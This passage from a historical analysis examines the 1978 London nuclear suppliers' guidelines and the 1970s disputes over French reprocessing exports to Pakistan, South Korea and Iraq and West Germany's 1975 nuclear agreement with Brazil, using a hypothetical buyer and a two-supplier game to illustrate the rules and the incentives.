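The buyer's government is responsible for physical protection, meaning guards, barriers and controlled access, but the supplier and buyer should agree on the level of protection. An annex sets three categories. The strictest starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both amounts are a quarter or less of the IAEA's significant quantity, so the strictest protection applies well before a store holds enough for a bomb. At that level, only people whose trustworthiness the authorities have checked may enter, and guards must be in close contact with forces that can respond to an attack. Uranium enriched to less than 10 percent needs only an area with controlled access, and small amounts of it need only "prudent management practice".

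The buyer must also promise that if it passes the goods on, the next recipient will give the same assurances. This also applies to listed items that the buyer makes using the supplier's equipment or technology. To pass on heavy water, weapons-usable material or the most sensitive equipment and technology, the buyer also needs the original supplier's consent.

### Extra rules for sensitive plants

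The most original part of the guidelines covers copied plants. A buyer could study an imported enrichment plant, build another like it and claim the second as its own work. Under paragraph 6, the buyer's assurance against explosive use, the physical protection rules and the safeguards all extend to any enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant that uses the supplier's technology. But a supplier would often struggle to prove that the buyer had used its technology.

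Under the London Guidelines, suppliers presumed that a buyer's later plants of the same type copied the technology they had supplied. Before the sale, the buyer had to agree to safeguards on any plant "of the same type" that started operating within an agreed period of at least 20 years. The presumption was "conclusive" during that period, so the buyer could not rebut it by showing that its own engineers had designed the plant. The period began when the supplied plant first operated. If the supplier provided only technology, the period began when the buyer's first plant of that type started operating, so the buyer could not use up the period by delaying construction.

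"The same type" means the same basic process. The annex distinguishes four ways of enriching uranium: gaseous diffusion, gas centrifuges, jet nozzles and vortex tubes. It also names one reprocessing method and three ways of making heavy water. A buyer that imports a centrifuge plant must accept inspection of any other centrifuge plant, but the presumption does not extend to a diffusion plant. For processes the annex does not name, suppliers would apply "a similar approach".

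After the 20 years, only the presumption against the buyer ends. Safeguards on existing plants continue, and the supplier can still identify a later plant as one that uses its technology, though it must consult the buyer first. The buyer must at all times keep in force an agreement that lets the IAEA inspect plants identified this way.

The same rules apply when a supplier sells only a plant's "major critical components". For enrichment, these are the parts that separate isotopes, such as diffusion barriers, complete centrifuge assemblies, nozzle units or vortex units. The annex lists no such components for reprocessing or heavy water. For those plants, a supplier that provides "a significant fraction" of the essential items, together with the know-how to build and run the plant, counts as having sold the plant. The suppliers did not specify how large a fraction was significant.

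The London Guidelines defined technology narrowly, as technical data "in physical form", such as drawings and manuals, that the supplier's government designated as important. This left out published information, and apparently also what an engineer teaches in conversation or a trainee remembers. Paragraph 15 partly made up for this by calling for "prudence" from suppliers where other transfers of technology might lead to nuclear material without safeguards, but it gave no test of prudence.

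Under paragraph 8, a buyer should agree not to design or operate an imported enrichment plant, or one based on the same technology, to enrich uranium beyond 20 percent without the supplier's consent. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent, but most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by that point. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium the plant started with, it has to remove only about 27 more to reach weapons grade.

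Paragraph 9 concerns weapons-usable material, including the plutonium that forms in an imported reactor. The suppliers "recognize the importance" of contracts under which supplier and buyer must agree on how the buyer reprocesses, stores or uses this material. But they need only "endeavour" to include such terms "whenever appropriate and practicable". A firm could therefore sell a reactor without any say over whether the buyer later extracted the plutonium.

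Paragraph 7 contains only a general appeal for restraint on whether to sell an enrichment or reprocessing plant at all. It names no country or region to which suppliers should refuse sales and does not require buyers to belong to the NPT. Suppliers should encourage buyers to accept "supplier involvement" or multinational participation instead of a purely national plant, but a buyer can decline and still receive the plant. The group did not replace this appeal with specific criteria until the edition that the IAEA (2011) published.

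### Violations and changes to the rules

If a supplier believes a buyer has broken its undertakings, for example by exploding a nuclear device or ending safeguards illegally, the suppliers should consult promptly to establish what happened. During these talks, no supplier should undermine measures another may take. They should then agree on a response, which "could include" ending nuclear transfers to that buyer.

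This procedure does not cut off supplies automatically. One reluctant supplier could prevent an agreed response, although the others could still stop their own exports. It is also unclear whether the procedure applies to a bomb made entirely from material the buyer produced itself. The clause mentions a nuclear explosion as a leading example of a violation, but it concerns breaches of understandings between supplier and buyer, and such a bomb might not breach any.

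Under the guidelines, suppliers should consult other governments before a sale in sensitive cases that might add to the risk of conflict, but only "as each deems appropriate". A supplier could therefore sell to an unstable region without consulting anyone.

Under paragraph 5, the suppliers "will jointly reconsider" their safeguards requirements whenever appropriate, but paragraph 16 requires unanimous consent for any resulting change.

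### What was new since 1974

The quantity limits and reactor entries are almost the same as those in the Zangger Committee's memoranda, which the IAEA had published in 1974. The main additions concern what a buyer could learn from a sale and what it might build afterwards:

| | Zangger memoranda, 1974 | London Guidelines, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT | All non-nuclear-weapon states |
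| Technology | No rule | Technical data for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants |
| Heavy-water plants | Not on the list | On the list |
| Enrichment equipment | "Major items", without examples | Seven kinds of item, including centrifuge assemblies and diffusion barriers |
| Copies of a supplied plant | No rule | Safeguards, with a presumption of copying for at least 20 years |
| Physical protection | No rule | Three levels of protection |
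| Re-export | Safeguards in the next country, if it is outside the NPT | The original assurances, plus the supplier's consent for the most sensitive goods |
| Suspected violations | No rule | Consultation among suppliers |

Covering a wider range of buyers mattered because NPT members, which already had safeguards on all their nuclear material, had not necessarily promised their suppliers anything about resale, physical security or enrichment above 20 percent. For buyers outside the treaty, the rule on copies was the larger change.

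### Veltania buys a centrifuge plant

Suppose Veltania, the hypothetical country outside the NPT, still runs its home-built reactor on its own natural uranium, with no inspectors. It orders a centrifuge plant from a member of the group, and the plant opens in 1984.

Before delivery, Veltania's government promises in writing that neither the plant nor its product will contribute to a nuclear explosive. It agrees with the supplier on how to guard the site, and signs an agreement that lets the IAEA inspect the plant. Under the agency's rules for item-specific safeguards, that agreement also bars any other military use, so Veltania cannot use the plant's uranium to fuel a naval submarine. It accepts the 20 percent limit and promises not to pass on the plant, its centrifuges or the drawings without the supplier's consent. It also accepts safeguards on every other centrifuge plant it opens until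 at least 2004.

The supplier should have considered whether to sell at all and suggested joint ownership. If Veltania rejected that suggestion, the supplier could complete the sale without breaching the guidelines.

Inspectors now follow all the uranium that passes through the imported plant, including uranium that Veltania mined itself. If Veltania loads some of the plant's enriched uranium into its home-built reactor, safeguards also cover the reactor for as long as it holds that uranium, and they cover any plutonium that forms from it. If Veltania opens a second centrifuge plant in 1995, the agency has the right to inspect it even if Veltanian engineers designed every part. Hiding the second plant would break Veltania's undertaking, but the guidelines give inspectors no new means of finding it.

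After the sale, Veltania can still make a bomb from its own reactor's plutonium without breaking its promises to the supplier or the IAEA, as long as it uses only its own uranium and builds the reprocessing plant without foreign help. It can also develop gaseous diffusion, because a diffusion plant is a different type from the one it bought. The diffusion plant would need safeguards only if it used the supplier's technology, and someone would have to identify that use.

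If Veltania had been running a small centrifuge plant before the sale, the presumption would not cover that plant either, because it applies to plants built during the agreed period. Veltania would have to avoid using the supplier's drawings to improve the plant, but inspectors with no right of entry would find it hard to tell whether it had used them.

Full-scope safeguards would have closed each of these legal routes.

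### What the governments added in their letters

Some governments went beyond the common text in their letters. Poland and Czechoslovakia announced that they would export listed items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if all its nuclear activities were under safeguards. The Soviet Union and East Germany supported the same principle but did not adopt it for their own exports. The Soviet Union declared its "determination to continue its efforts" to secure agreement among suppliers, and East Germany said that it would go on advocating such agreements. This position spared the Soviet Union a commercial sacrifice that France and West Germany would not have shared. Canada reserved the right to apply "other principles considered pertinent by it", which allowed it to set stricter terms.

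Other governments used their letters to qualify their commitments. Italy stressed that the guidelines could not limit its rights and obligations under Article IV of the NPT, which covers peaceful nuclear cooperation. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany said they would apply the rules to trade within the European Community in the light of the Community's treaties, which could limit how far they controlled sales to one another.

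When the guidelines appeared, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland admitted that they lacked the laws to apply the rules on technology in full. These rules were the most important addition to those of 1974, and three of the fifteen suppliers could not yet fully apply them. All three promised to do so once they had the laws, but gave no date. Switzerland took more than nine years. It reported in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1987) that it had applied the technology rules fully since 1 April 1987. Belgium passed a law in 1981, but the decree implementing it took effect only on 15 September 1989, according to its report in the IAEA's circular of the same title (1989).

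## Competition for reactor sales and France's reprocessing contracts

While the suppliers were negotiating in London, France was arranging to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and a research reactor that ran on weapons-grade uranium to Iraq. The guidelines prevented none of these sales, but only the Iraqi one went through. South Korea gave up its plant under American pressure, and France eventually cancelled Pakistan's contract.

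### Why suppliers competed

Oil-exporting states had quadrupled the price of oil by January 1974, after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Auffant (2022), in *Oil for Atoms*, reports that observers expected the oil import bill of the non-communist countries to rise from $45 billion in 1973 to $116 billion in 1974. Importing countries wanted another source of electricity and needed something expensive to sell to the oil producers, and reactors met both needs.

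In March 1974 the French government announced that it would build more than 50 reactors at home within a decade. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, attributes French exports to a saturated home market, but a plan of that size suggests otherwise. Auffant's explanation, that French officials hoped foreign orders would help pay for the reactors at home and reduce the trade deficit, fits 1974 better. West Germany, by contrast, was short of domestic orders. Protesters were opposing new plants, and in February 1975 they occupied a reactor site at Wyhl, near the French border. Kraftwerk Union, the Siemens subsidiary that built the country's reactors, needed customers abroad.

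France and West Germany both took business from the United States. According to Sarkar, the French share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 to 18 percent between 1965–69 and 1975–79, and the West German share rose from 7.5 to 20 percent. Joskow and Baughman (1976), in *The Future of the U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry*, calculated that two or three of the five American reactor vendors would have to win more foreign orders or leave the market. *International nuclear industry today*, an article from the same period, reported that the United States had fallen behind other industrial countries in reprocessing.

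The United States had also weakened its position as a supplier of fuel. Western Europe and Japan depended on American plants for enriched uranium, but in July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term enrichment contracts. It did so for commercial reasons and gave little thought to how allies would react. Foreign governments now doubted that they could rely on American fuel, and France and West Germany had another reason to develop enrichment and reprocessing themselves and to sell the technology abroad.

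Iran's orders show how competition could lead a supplier to offer more. In June 1974 France agreed to supply reactors to Iran, starting with two of 950 megawatts for at least $1 billion. Iran's prime minister, Amir-Abbas Hoveyda, also wanted a stake in EURODIF, the consortium building France's first commercial enrichment plant. Jean Blancard, the French government's chief energy delegate, wanted to limit Iran to 3.5 percent, partly because other Gulf states might ask for the same. By October, a rival supplier, Kraftwerk Union, was negotiating to sell Iran two larger reactors. This helped persuade Blancard to accept a bigger share, and EURODIF's shortage of money also helped Iran's case. Iran obtained the right to 10 percent in return for a $1 billion loan, though the stake did not put an enrichment plant in Iran.

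American negotiators faced the same pressure. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) describes a draft agreement they offered Iran in May 1976. It gave the United States the option to buy back the spent fuel from reactors it supplied. If the United States declined and Iran could not arrange a plant with foreign partners, Iran could reprocess the fuel itself. Henry Kissinger insisted that Washington would always buy back the fuel. American officials wanted to respect Iran's rights as a member of the NPT, but they also feared that strict terms would send the Shah to less careful suppliers. Pentagon officials had estimated that the 20,000 megawatts of reactors he planned would produce enough plutonium each year for 600 to 700 warheads. Iran rejected the draft, and the two governments never signed an agreement.

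### A game with two suppliers

A simple game shows why suppliers might loosen their terms even if none wanted the buyer to have a bomb. Suppose two suppliers are competing for a reactor order worth 100 points of profit from Veltania, a hypothetical country. Each can offer the reactor alone or add a reprocessing plant. If they make the same offer, each has an even chance of winning, so its average profit is 50 points. If only one adds the plant, it wins the order.

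The plant raises the chance that Veltania will build a weapon by 20 percentage points. Each supplier would regard that weapon as a loss of 200 points, whoever sold the plant, so the added risk costs each of them 40 points on average. One supplier's results are then:

| | Rival offers only a reactor | Rival adds a reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier offers only a reactor | 50 | −40 |
| Supplier adds a reprocessing plant | 60 | 10 |

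A supplier does better by adding the plant, whatever its rival does. If the rival offers only a reactor, adding the plant raises the supplier's result from 50 to 60. If the rival adds the plant, matching the offer raises the supplier's result from −40 to 10. Both suppliers therefore add the plant and get 10 points each, although they would have got 50 each if neither had added it. The same reasoning applies if they offer looser safeguards instead. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, an article written during this competition, describes exporters undercutting one another's safeguards and political conditions in this way.

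If the suppliers feared a weapon more, their incentives would change, but the problem would remain. Suppose each counts a weapon as a loss of 300 points, so that the added risk amounts to a loss of 60. A supplier whose rival offers only a reactor now gains 50 by also offering only a reactor and 40 by adding the plant, so it holds back. But if it expects the rival to add the plant, holding back brings −60 and matching the offer brings −10, because refusing would lose the order without preventing the risk. Two suppliers that both want restraint can therefore still end up selling the plant if neither trusts the other to refuse. American officials reasoned similarly in 1974, arguing that if the United States did not supply reactors, another country would, possibly under weaker safeguards.

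A common rule against adding the plant solves this second version of the game, as long as each supplier believes the other will keep to it. In the first version, a supplier still gains 10 points by breaking the rule, so it needs another reason to comply. If the rival responds by adding a plant to its own offer at the next order, the supplier that cheated earns 10 points on that order instead of 50. The prospect of losing 40 points later can outweigh an immediate gain of 10, but only if the rival finds out and further orders are likely. Regular consultation helps suppliers detect cheating. Further orders are harder to count on when a single contract can keep a country's reactor industry in work for years.

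The London Guidelines only partly limited how suppliers could compete for reactor sales. Members could no longer win orders by not requiring safeguards, but they could still compete by offering a reprocessing plant. The guidelines also could not bind suppliers outside the group or stop a buyer from wanting a bomb.

Suppliers that follow common rules can also still differ in how much they fear proliferation. In France, followers of Charles de Gaulle had long argued that more nuclear-armed states would weaken the dominance of the superpowers and give middle-sized powers more freedom to act. A government that believed this would put the loss from Veltania's bomb well below 200 points and would see little reason to give up a sale.

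### The plant for Pakistan

Pakistan began its weapons programme after India defeated it in the 1971 war. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power after the defeat, assembled the country's leading nuclear scientists within weeks and told them to build a weapon in three years. According to Cleary, Pakistan began negotiating with a French company for reprocessing technology in 1973. In December 1974 its atomic energy commission signed a contract with the French engineering firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN) for a prototype reprocessing plant.

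Pakistan had only one power reactor, a heavy-water model from Canada, and no obvious civil need for separated plutonium. Philip Habib, a senior State Department official, told Kissinger that Bhutto wanted "to build a bomb". Even a small plant would have separated enough plutonium for a weapon. If each tonne of spent fuel from a heavy-water reactor contains about 3 kilograms of plutonium, and losses are ignored, a plant that handled 10 tonnes a year would separate about 30 kilograms, nearly four of the IAEA's significant quantities.

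France, Pakistan and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement for the reprocessing plant on 18 March 1976. The next day President Ford asked Bhutto in a letter to consider giving up his plans for reprocessing and heavy-water plants. The agreement would have let inspectors check the reprocessing plant, but Ford evidently did not think that was enough, given how quickly separated plutonium can be made into a weapon.

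Bhutto refused. Kissinger held back the sale of A-7 attack aircraft but did not cut off other military aid, arguing that Pakistan was an ally and that aid would give Washington something to withhold later. In July he remarked that non-proliferation was "not our only objective in South Asia". He visited Pakistan in August, and the Americans offered it 100 of the aircraft if it gave up reprocessing, but the offer failed. Pakistan's leaders had little faith in American promises after the wars of 1965 and 1971. Few American weapons had arrived since Ford lifted an arms embargo in 1975, so, as Kissinger observed, withholding them would change little. Kissinger may have made matters worse by publicizing the dispute. Indian diplomats in Washington, who had no sympathy for the plant, thought that Bhutto could no longer give it up without appearing to surrender.

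The French government preferred Pakistan to cancel the contract. By September 1975 it had told Washington that it would not do so itself, but President Giscard had said that France would not oppose American efforts to persuade Pakistan to cancel. According to Sarkar, France preferred this because the state would then not have to compensate its own industry, and Giscard's opponents could not accuse him of giving in to the Americans. The most important of those opponents was his prime minister, the Gaullist Jacques Chirac. In August 1976 Chirac publicly refused to discuss the contract with Washington, calling it a matter of French sovereignty.

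Chirac resigned later that month, and Giscard replaced him with a loyal supporter, Raymond Barre. Giscard then created a council on nuclear exports, through which the foreign ministry could oversee the foreign business of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). The CEA strongly favoured sales and had nearly monopolised export policy. It kept some influence because the diplomats needed its technical advice, and one of its experts told the foreign ministry that anyone could do reprocessing. But in December 1976 France announced that it would authorise no new exports of reprocessing plants, though the announcement did not cancel the contract with Pakistan.

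President Jimmy Carter, who took office the following month, had no more success with Bhutto. In April 1977 his officials proposed a package of military aid, economic aid and American financing for a French power reactor. Carter was willing to sell some aircraft but questioned why the United States should pay for the reactor. By September, after General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq had overthrown Bhutto, the United States had stopped development aid to Pakistan because of the reprocessing contract.

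Meanwhile France proposed changing the plant to use "co-processing", which would leave the plutonium mixed with uranium for use as reactor fuel. Pakistan would then have needed a further chemical step to obtain plutonium for a bomb. Pakistan refused, which made the civil justification for the plant even harder to believe. France decided to cancel the sale, and informed Washington at the end of May 1978.

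The contract was by then more than three years old, and cancelling it could not recover any drawings SGN had already delivered. American intelligence analysts nevertheless expected the loss of the plant to sharply reduce the odds that Pakistan would build a nuclear explosive. They were wrong, because Pakistan was already pursuing uranium enrichment with centrifuges.

### South Korea and Iraq

The Americans had far more leverage over South Korea than over Pakistan, where they had no troops to withdraw. President Park Chung-hee had decided in December 1974 to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme, and his government negotiated with France for a pilot reprocessing plant. American officials threatened to end help for South Korea's civil nuclear programme and, more seriously, to withdraw the troops who protected it from North Korea. James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary, told Park in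 August 1975 that a South Korean bomb would give the Soviet Union a justification for threatening South Korea with nuclear weapons. South Korea cancelled the plant in December 1975 according to Cleary, or in January 1976 according to Sarkar. France accepted the decision, as it had said it would.

Iraq was a harder case for the rules the suppliers were discussing because it belonged to the NPT. In 1974 the Iraqi government threatened to expel a French oil company unless France treated Iraq as favourably as Iran. It asked for a gas-cooled reactor fuelled with natural uranium, a type better suited to making weapons-grade plutonium than to generating electricity. Blancard warned that the export would be "a limited step, but still a step, towards a nuclear weapon". Chirac pursued the deal anyway because Iraq was France's second-largest oil supplier. French officials persuaded the Iraqis to accept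 an Osiris-type research reactor instead, and Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, came to Paris in September 1975 to sign the cooperation agreement. On his way there, he reportedly described the project as "the first Arab attempt at nuclear arming".

France promised strong safeguards and the constant presence of its own technicians at Osirak, the reactor it sold to Iraq. But the reactor ran on weapons-grade uranium, so Iraq would receive material it could use in a bomb without building an enrichment plant. Canada's proposal for full-scope safeguards would not have prevented the sale, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already required them of Iraq. Israel did not trust the safeguards and bombed the reactor in 1981.

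### Why France changed course

Giscard's own concern about proliferation partly explains the change. He was the first president of the Fifth Republic from outside the Gaullist movement, and he wanted better relations with Washington. Yet he let the contract with Pakistan stand throughout 1975 and 1976, and the Iraqi agreement went ahead while he was president. The announcement on reprocessing plants came only after Chirac had left office and the foreign ministry had gained some control over the CEA. A review in La Vie des idées (2016) of a book by the political scientist Florent Pouponneau describes the change as a gradual retreat from 1974 onwards. The book attributes this retreat to bureaucratic and political struggles within France and between governments.

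American officials also tried to secure French cooperation by offering concessions. In September 1975 the State Department recommended using concessions on French trade with the Soviet bloc "to maximize French responsiveness" on nuclear exports. Washington decided to allow a French reactor sale to the Soviet Union and to simplify the licensing of French reactors based on American designs. In May 1976 Kissinger advised Ford to let an American company sell France an advanced computer, the CYBER 76, for its nuclear weapons programme. He wrote that the sale could help win French agreement to tighter guidelines on reprocessing plants. Sarkar concludes that such bargains worked in France because the state controlled the nuclear industry and could make it comply.

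Kissinger's memorandum shows what he hoped to obtain, but not why Giscard acted. Giscard had agreed not to obstruct American pressure on Pakistan and South Korea before Kissinger recommended the computer sale. Secret American help for French nuclear weapons is even weaker evidence of a bargain over exports. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* traces that policy to Richard Nixon, who changed course well before India's test. The concessions probably made it easier for Giscard to defend cooperation at home, where his opponents were quick to accuse him of obeying Washington. His new foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, told Ford and Kissinger in October 1976 that France wanted its policy to appear "independent even though it is coordinated with you".

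Commercial interest explains the terms of France's decision better than it explains why France made it. France gave up future sales of reprocessing plants but could still sell power reactors, which were the larger business. It also avoided breaking a signed contract until 1978. The December announcement dismayed the West German government, which had promised Brazil a reprocessing plant and had to defend that sale without French support.

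## West Germany's 1975 agreement with Brazil

West Germany and Brazil signed their nuclear agreement on 27 June 1975, two months after the suppliers first met in London. Brazil had a military government and had not joined the NPT. It was to receive reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing, which together would let it make its own fuel and recover plutonium from the spent fuel. Norman Gall (1976), an early critic, expected the deal to be the largest transfer of nuclear technology ever made to a developing country. West Germany never cancelled the agreement, although France eventually cancelled its own much smaller contract with Pakistan.

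### Reactors, uranium and the jet nozzle

In *From Bonn with love*, Bandarra (2021) describes a plan for eight power plants over 15 years, along with enrichment facilities and training for Brazilian staff. In *Roots of animosity*, Hilfrich (2014) counts only two plants. The two figures probably describe different stages of the plan. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, mentions a pending fuel purchase for two German-built reactors, which suggests that Brazil had ordered two and hoped to add six. Both historians value the agreement at about 12 billion marks and call it West Germany's largest export deal up to that time.

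West Germany would also gain access to Brazil's uranium deposits, although nobody knew how large they were. Five joint companies were to carry out the work, and Brazil created a state enterprise, Nuclebras, to manage its side.

Brazil wanted to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, which URENCO had perfected. West Germany could not sell them without the consent of its British and Dutch partners, and both refused. In April 1975 a British diplomat told Bonn that it was acting in a "fairly irresponsible way". The remaining option was the jet nozzle, a process that E. W. Becker had developed at the Karlsruhe research centre and that no one had yet used on a commercial scale.

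In a nozzle plant, compressors drive a mixture of uranium hexafluoride and a much lighter gas at high speed around a tight curve. The molecules that contain uranium-238 are slightly heavier and move further towards the outer wall, where a sharp edge splits the stream in two. Each pass changes the proportions of the isotopes only a little, so the plant must put the gas through many stages and compress it again before each one. Most of the mixture is the lighter gas, which contains no uranium, so the plant uses a great deal of electricity to move gas that it is not enriching.

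West German developers wanted a large foreign customer to help commercialize the process. Bandarra adds that the Paris Accords of 1954 barred West Germany from enriching uranium at home. That may overstate the restriction, since Chancellor Helmut Schmidt later concluded that the country needed its own enrichment plant.

Peter Hermes, the Foreign Office official who negotiated the agreement, saw an advantage in the nozzle's inefficiency. He thought centrifuges were too dangerous to sell because they could produce weapons-grade uranium, whereas Brazil would find it difficult to misuse a process that needed so much power. Other officials claimed that the nozzle could not enrich uranium beyond 40 percent. These assurances were weak, because a government that badly wants a bomb may accept the extra expense of an inefficient process, and enrichment to 40 percent is nearly all the work needed to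 reach weapons grade. South Africa had licensed the nozzle technology in 1974, and according to Bandarra it later adapted the technology to make nuclear explosives.

### What Brazil and West Germany wanted

A few years earlier, Brazil had turned down a West German offer and bought its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American firm Westinghouse, which offered cheaper electricity and American export credit. Brazil's leaders came to regret depending on American fuel after Washington stopped signing long-term enrichment contracts in July 1974. Brazil approached Westinghouse about a complete fuel cycle, but the US government prohibited the firm from exporting the sensitive parts. Brazil also negotiated with France, but got no clear answer.

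Relations with Washington gave Brazil further reasons for distrust. Documents published by the Wilson Center show that by December 1975 the United States was opposing a French transfer of American-origin nuclear material to Brazil. Foreign Minister Antônio Azeredo da Silveira later rejected an American offer of guaranteed fuel because it would leave Brazil in a "permanent position of dependence".

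Brazil probably had motives beyond energy and independence. The U.S. embassy's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* also listed Brazil's drive for major-power status and "the attraction of an explosives option". In the talks, West German negotiators mostly avoided the question of whether Brazil wanted a bomb.

West Germany needed the orders because, according to Hermes, domestic demand accounted for only 40 percent of the nuclear industry's business. The government also expected the agreement to create more than 100,000 jobs over 15 years. Schmidt, who had taken office in 1974 after a spy scandal forced Willy Brandt to resign, wanted to reduce unemployment quickly and needed the support of the unions and industry. His negotiators regarded the agreement as a model for sales to other developing countries, starting with Iran.

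The West German government also believed it had a right to make the sale. West Germany had agreed to give up nuclear weapons by joining the NPT, largely because the treaty guaranteed civil nuclear trade. Gerhard Flämig, a member of parliament from Schmidt's party, argued that joining would have made no sense if the country could not sign such a contract. Nuclear-weapon states already had the whole fuel cycle, and German officials thought it unfair for those states to decide what a competitor without nuclear weapons could sell.

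Some officials in Bonn disagreed. Hellmuth Roth, the Foreign Office's disarmament specialist, wrote in a memorandum shortly before the signing that it was a "self-delusion" to think the deal was compatible with non-proliferation. The foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, suggested consultations about the memorandum, but none took place, and in November officials shelved it as "no longer urgent".

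### Washington objects quietly

The United States had clear objections from the start, which Scowcroft summarised for Ford: Brazil had not joined the NPT, would not promise to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, had not ruled out "peaceful" nuclear explosives, and was now buying both enrichment and reprocessing technology.

In March 1975 Fred Iklé, of the US arms control agency, asked Bonn to wait until the suppliers had agreed on common rules. Hermes suspected that if West Germany waited, an American firm might take the order. American negotiators, still hoping for a delay, advised Washington in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany* to send invitations to a suppliers' meeting within days if it wanted Bonn to wait.

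In its formal reply, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State*, Bonn said that the agreement "should not be delayed any longer", in view of the legitimate interests of West German industry. Bonn planned only one control on Brazil's plutonium beyond IAEA safeguards, a requirement for West German consent to re-export it.

Ford did not raise the matter when he met the West Germans in mid-June, and Henry Kissinger only discussed how to present the deal to the press. Kissinger expected France to take the contract if West Germany gave it up, and he did not want to alienate two allies. He became more critical in 1976, when he told Genscher that perhaps suppliers should not sell any reprocessing plants, but he still did not ask West Germany to cancel the deal. Hermes later claimed that he had known of no official American criticism under Ford, but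 Hilfrich points out that Hermes was in the room when Kissinger voiced his doubts.

### Did the safeguards go beyond the NPT?

Bonn responded to American concerns about inspection by negotiating a safeguards agreement with Brazil and the IAEA. It took effect on 26 February 1976, and the agency published it as INFCIRC/237. Schmidt told an audience in Washington that the agreement gave Brazil "even greater duties toward nonproliferation" than NPT membership would have. Several Brazilian officials agreed, telling interviewers that the safeguards were more restrictive than the treaty's, according to the Wilson Center.

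The IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord de garanties du 26 février 1976* (1976) barred Brazil from using anything it received for nuclear explosives or for "any other military purpose". That ruled out uses such as naval fuel, which NPT safeguards allow. The ban also covered plants that Brazil built with West German technical information, and every later generation of material from those plants.

The agreement contained a 20-year presumption about copied plants, like the one the suppliers had just settled in London. Bonn's terms were broader than the London Guidelines in two ways. The presumption covered reactors and fuel factories as well as enrichment and reprocessing, and the definition of technical information included every form of transfer, not only documents. But the 20 years began when Bonn first notified the IAEA of a transfer of information, whereas under the guidelines they began when a plant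 started operating. A slow project could therefore use up much of the period before any plant opened.

The comparison with the NPT depends on whether one looks at the supplied plants or at the whole country:

| | NPT member | Brazil under INFCIRC/237 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material under inspection | All material in peaceful use, whoever supplied it | Material from West Germany, or made or processed with its supplies or information |
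| Promise not to make nuclear explosives | Applies to the whole country | Applies only to the items covered |
| Military uses other than explosives | Allowed | Forbidden for the items covered |
| Supplied equipment | Inspectors mainly follow the nuclear material | Also listed in an inventory |
| Plants built without West German help | Under safeguards | Outside the agreement, unless they handle covered items |

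Schmidt was right about the supplied plants but not about Brazil's duties as a whole, because Brazil promised only not to make nuclear weapons with West German help.

American critics also overstated their case. According to Bandarra, President Carter and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, believed that Brazil could copy the West German plants outside safeguards. The agreement required safeguards on such copies, although inspectors would have had to learn that they existed. A larger gap was that Brazil remained free to develop a different process by itself, which it did.

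### The quarrel of 1977

Carter had campaigned against the sale. In late November 1976 his vice-president-elect, Walter Mondale, asked Schmidt in confidence to do nothing irrevocable before the inauguration. Schmidt agreed to wait and accepted that political considerations might force him to give way. The next step was to send Brazil the blueprints of the plants, and Brazil soon complained about the delay.

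Mondale visited Bonn in late January 1977. Schmidt had asked him to keep their talks confidential, but American newspapers reported that the chancellor had agreed to look for ways to change the agreement. Schmidt was angry because his government thought there was nothing to renegotiate.

Hermes went to Washington in February with no authority to change or suspend the contract. The Americans proposed to guarantee Brazil's supply of enriched uranium so that it would not need its own enrichment or reprocessing. Hermes answered that recent American deliveries had been late, and that the offer would compete with fuel due from URENCO. When Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, warned that Brazil could use civil technology to build a bomb, Hermes replied, "India was supplied by others." He embarrassed the Americans with this reply but also conceded their point about civil programmes.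 Christopher warned of "highly unwelcome consequences" if Bonn sent the blueprints without consulting Washington again.

By then the dispute had become a matter of prestige. Politicians of every party in West Germany, including some who shared Carter's concerns, resented American pressure. At the end of March, Washington asked for comments within 72 hours on a non-proliferation statement Carter was about to make, and Schmidt took the request as an ultimatum. On 31 March he told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, "We cannot subject the implementation of our treaties to the consent of third parties." He then approved sending the blueprints and made sure they went before Carter spoke on 7 April.

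Carter wrote to Schmidt two weeks after that meeting to suggest that they stop arguing until they could talk in person. In mid-June, Bonn announced that it would no longer export reprocessing plants or technology. The announcement did not cover enrichment, and Schmidt told Carter that existing contracts would not be affected. West Germany thus kept the Brazilian sale and quietly dropped its plans for Iran.

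Some historians think French pressure did more than American pressure to bring about the June decision. France had stopped new reprocessing exports six months earlier and did not want West Germany to present the Brazilian agreement as a model. President Giscard warned Schmidt in May that France did not want to become an accomplice if the technology for Brazil turned out to be partly French. Schmidt assured him a month later that it was not. French motives were partly commercial, because France could earn more by reprocessing other countries' fuel than by helping them reprocess it themselves. West Germany had no comparable business to make up for lost exports.

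Sarkar argues that Washington failed to persuade West Germany because it had too few inducements to offer and because government and industry had looser ties there than in France. Carter's public campaign made matters worse, because Schmidt could not compromise without appearing to obey. But a quieter approach under Ford had not stopped the deal either. Schmidt's government wanted the contract badly enough to accept a quarrel with its most important ally.

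### The Dutch and the fuel for Brazil

Brazil's reactors would need enriched uranium long before a nozzle enrichment plant could supply it. In October 1976 URENCO's joint committee agreed to provide the first fuel. Delivery required the consent of all three partner governments, and the Dutch government withdrew its consent two months later.

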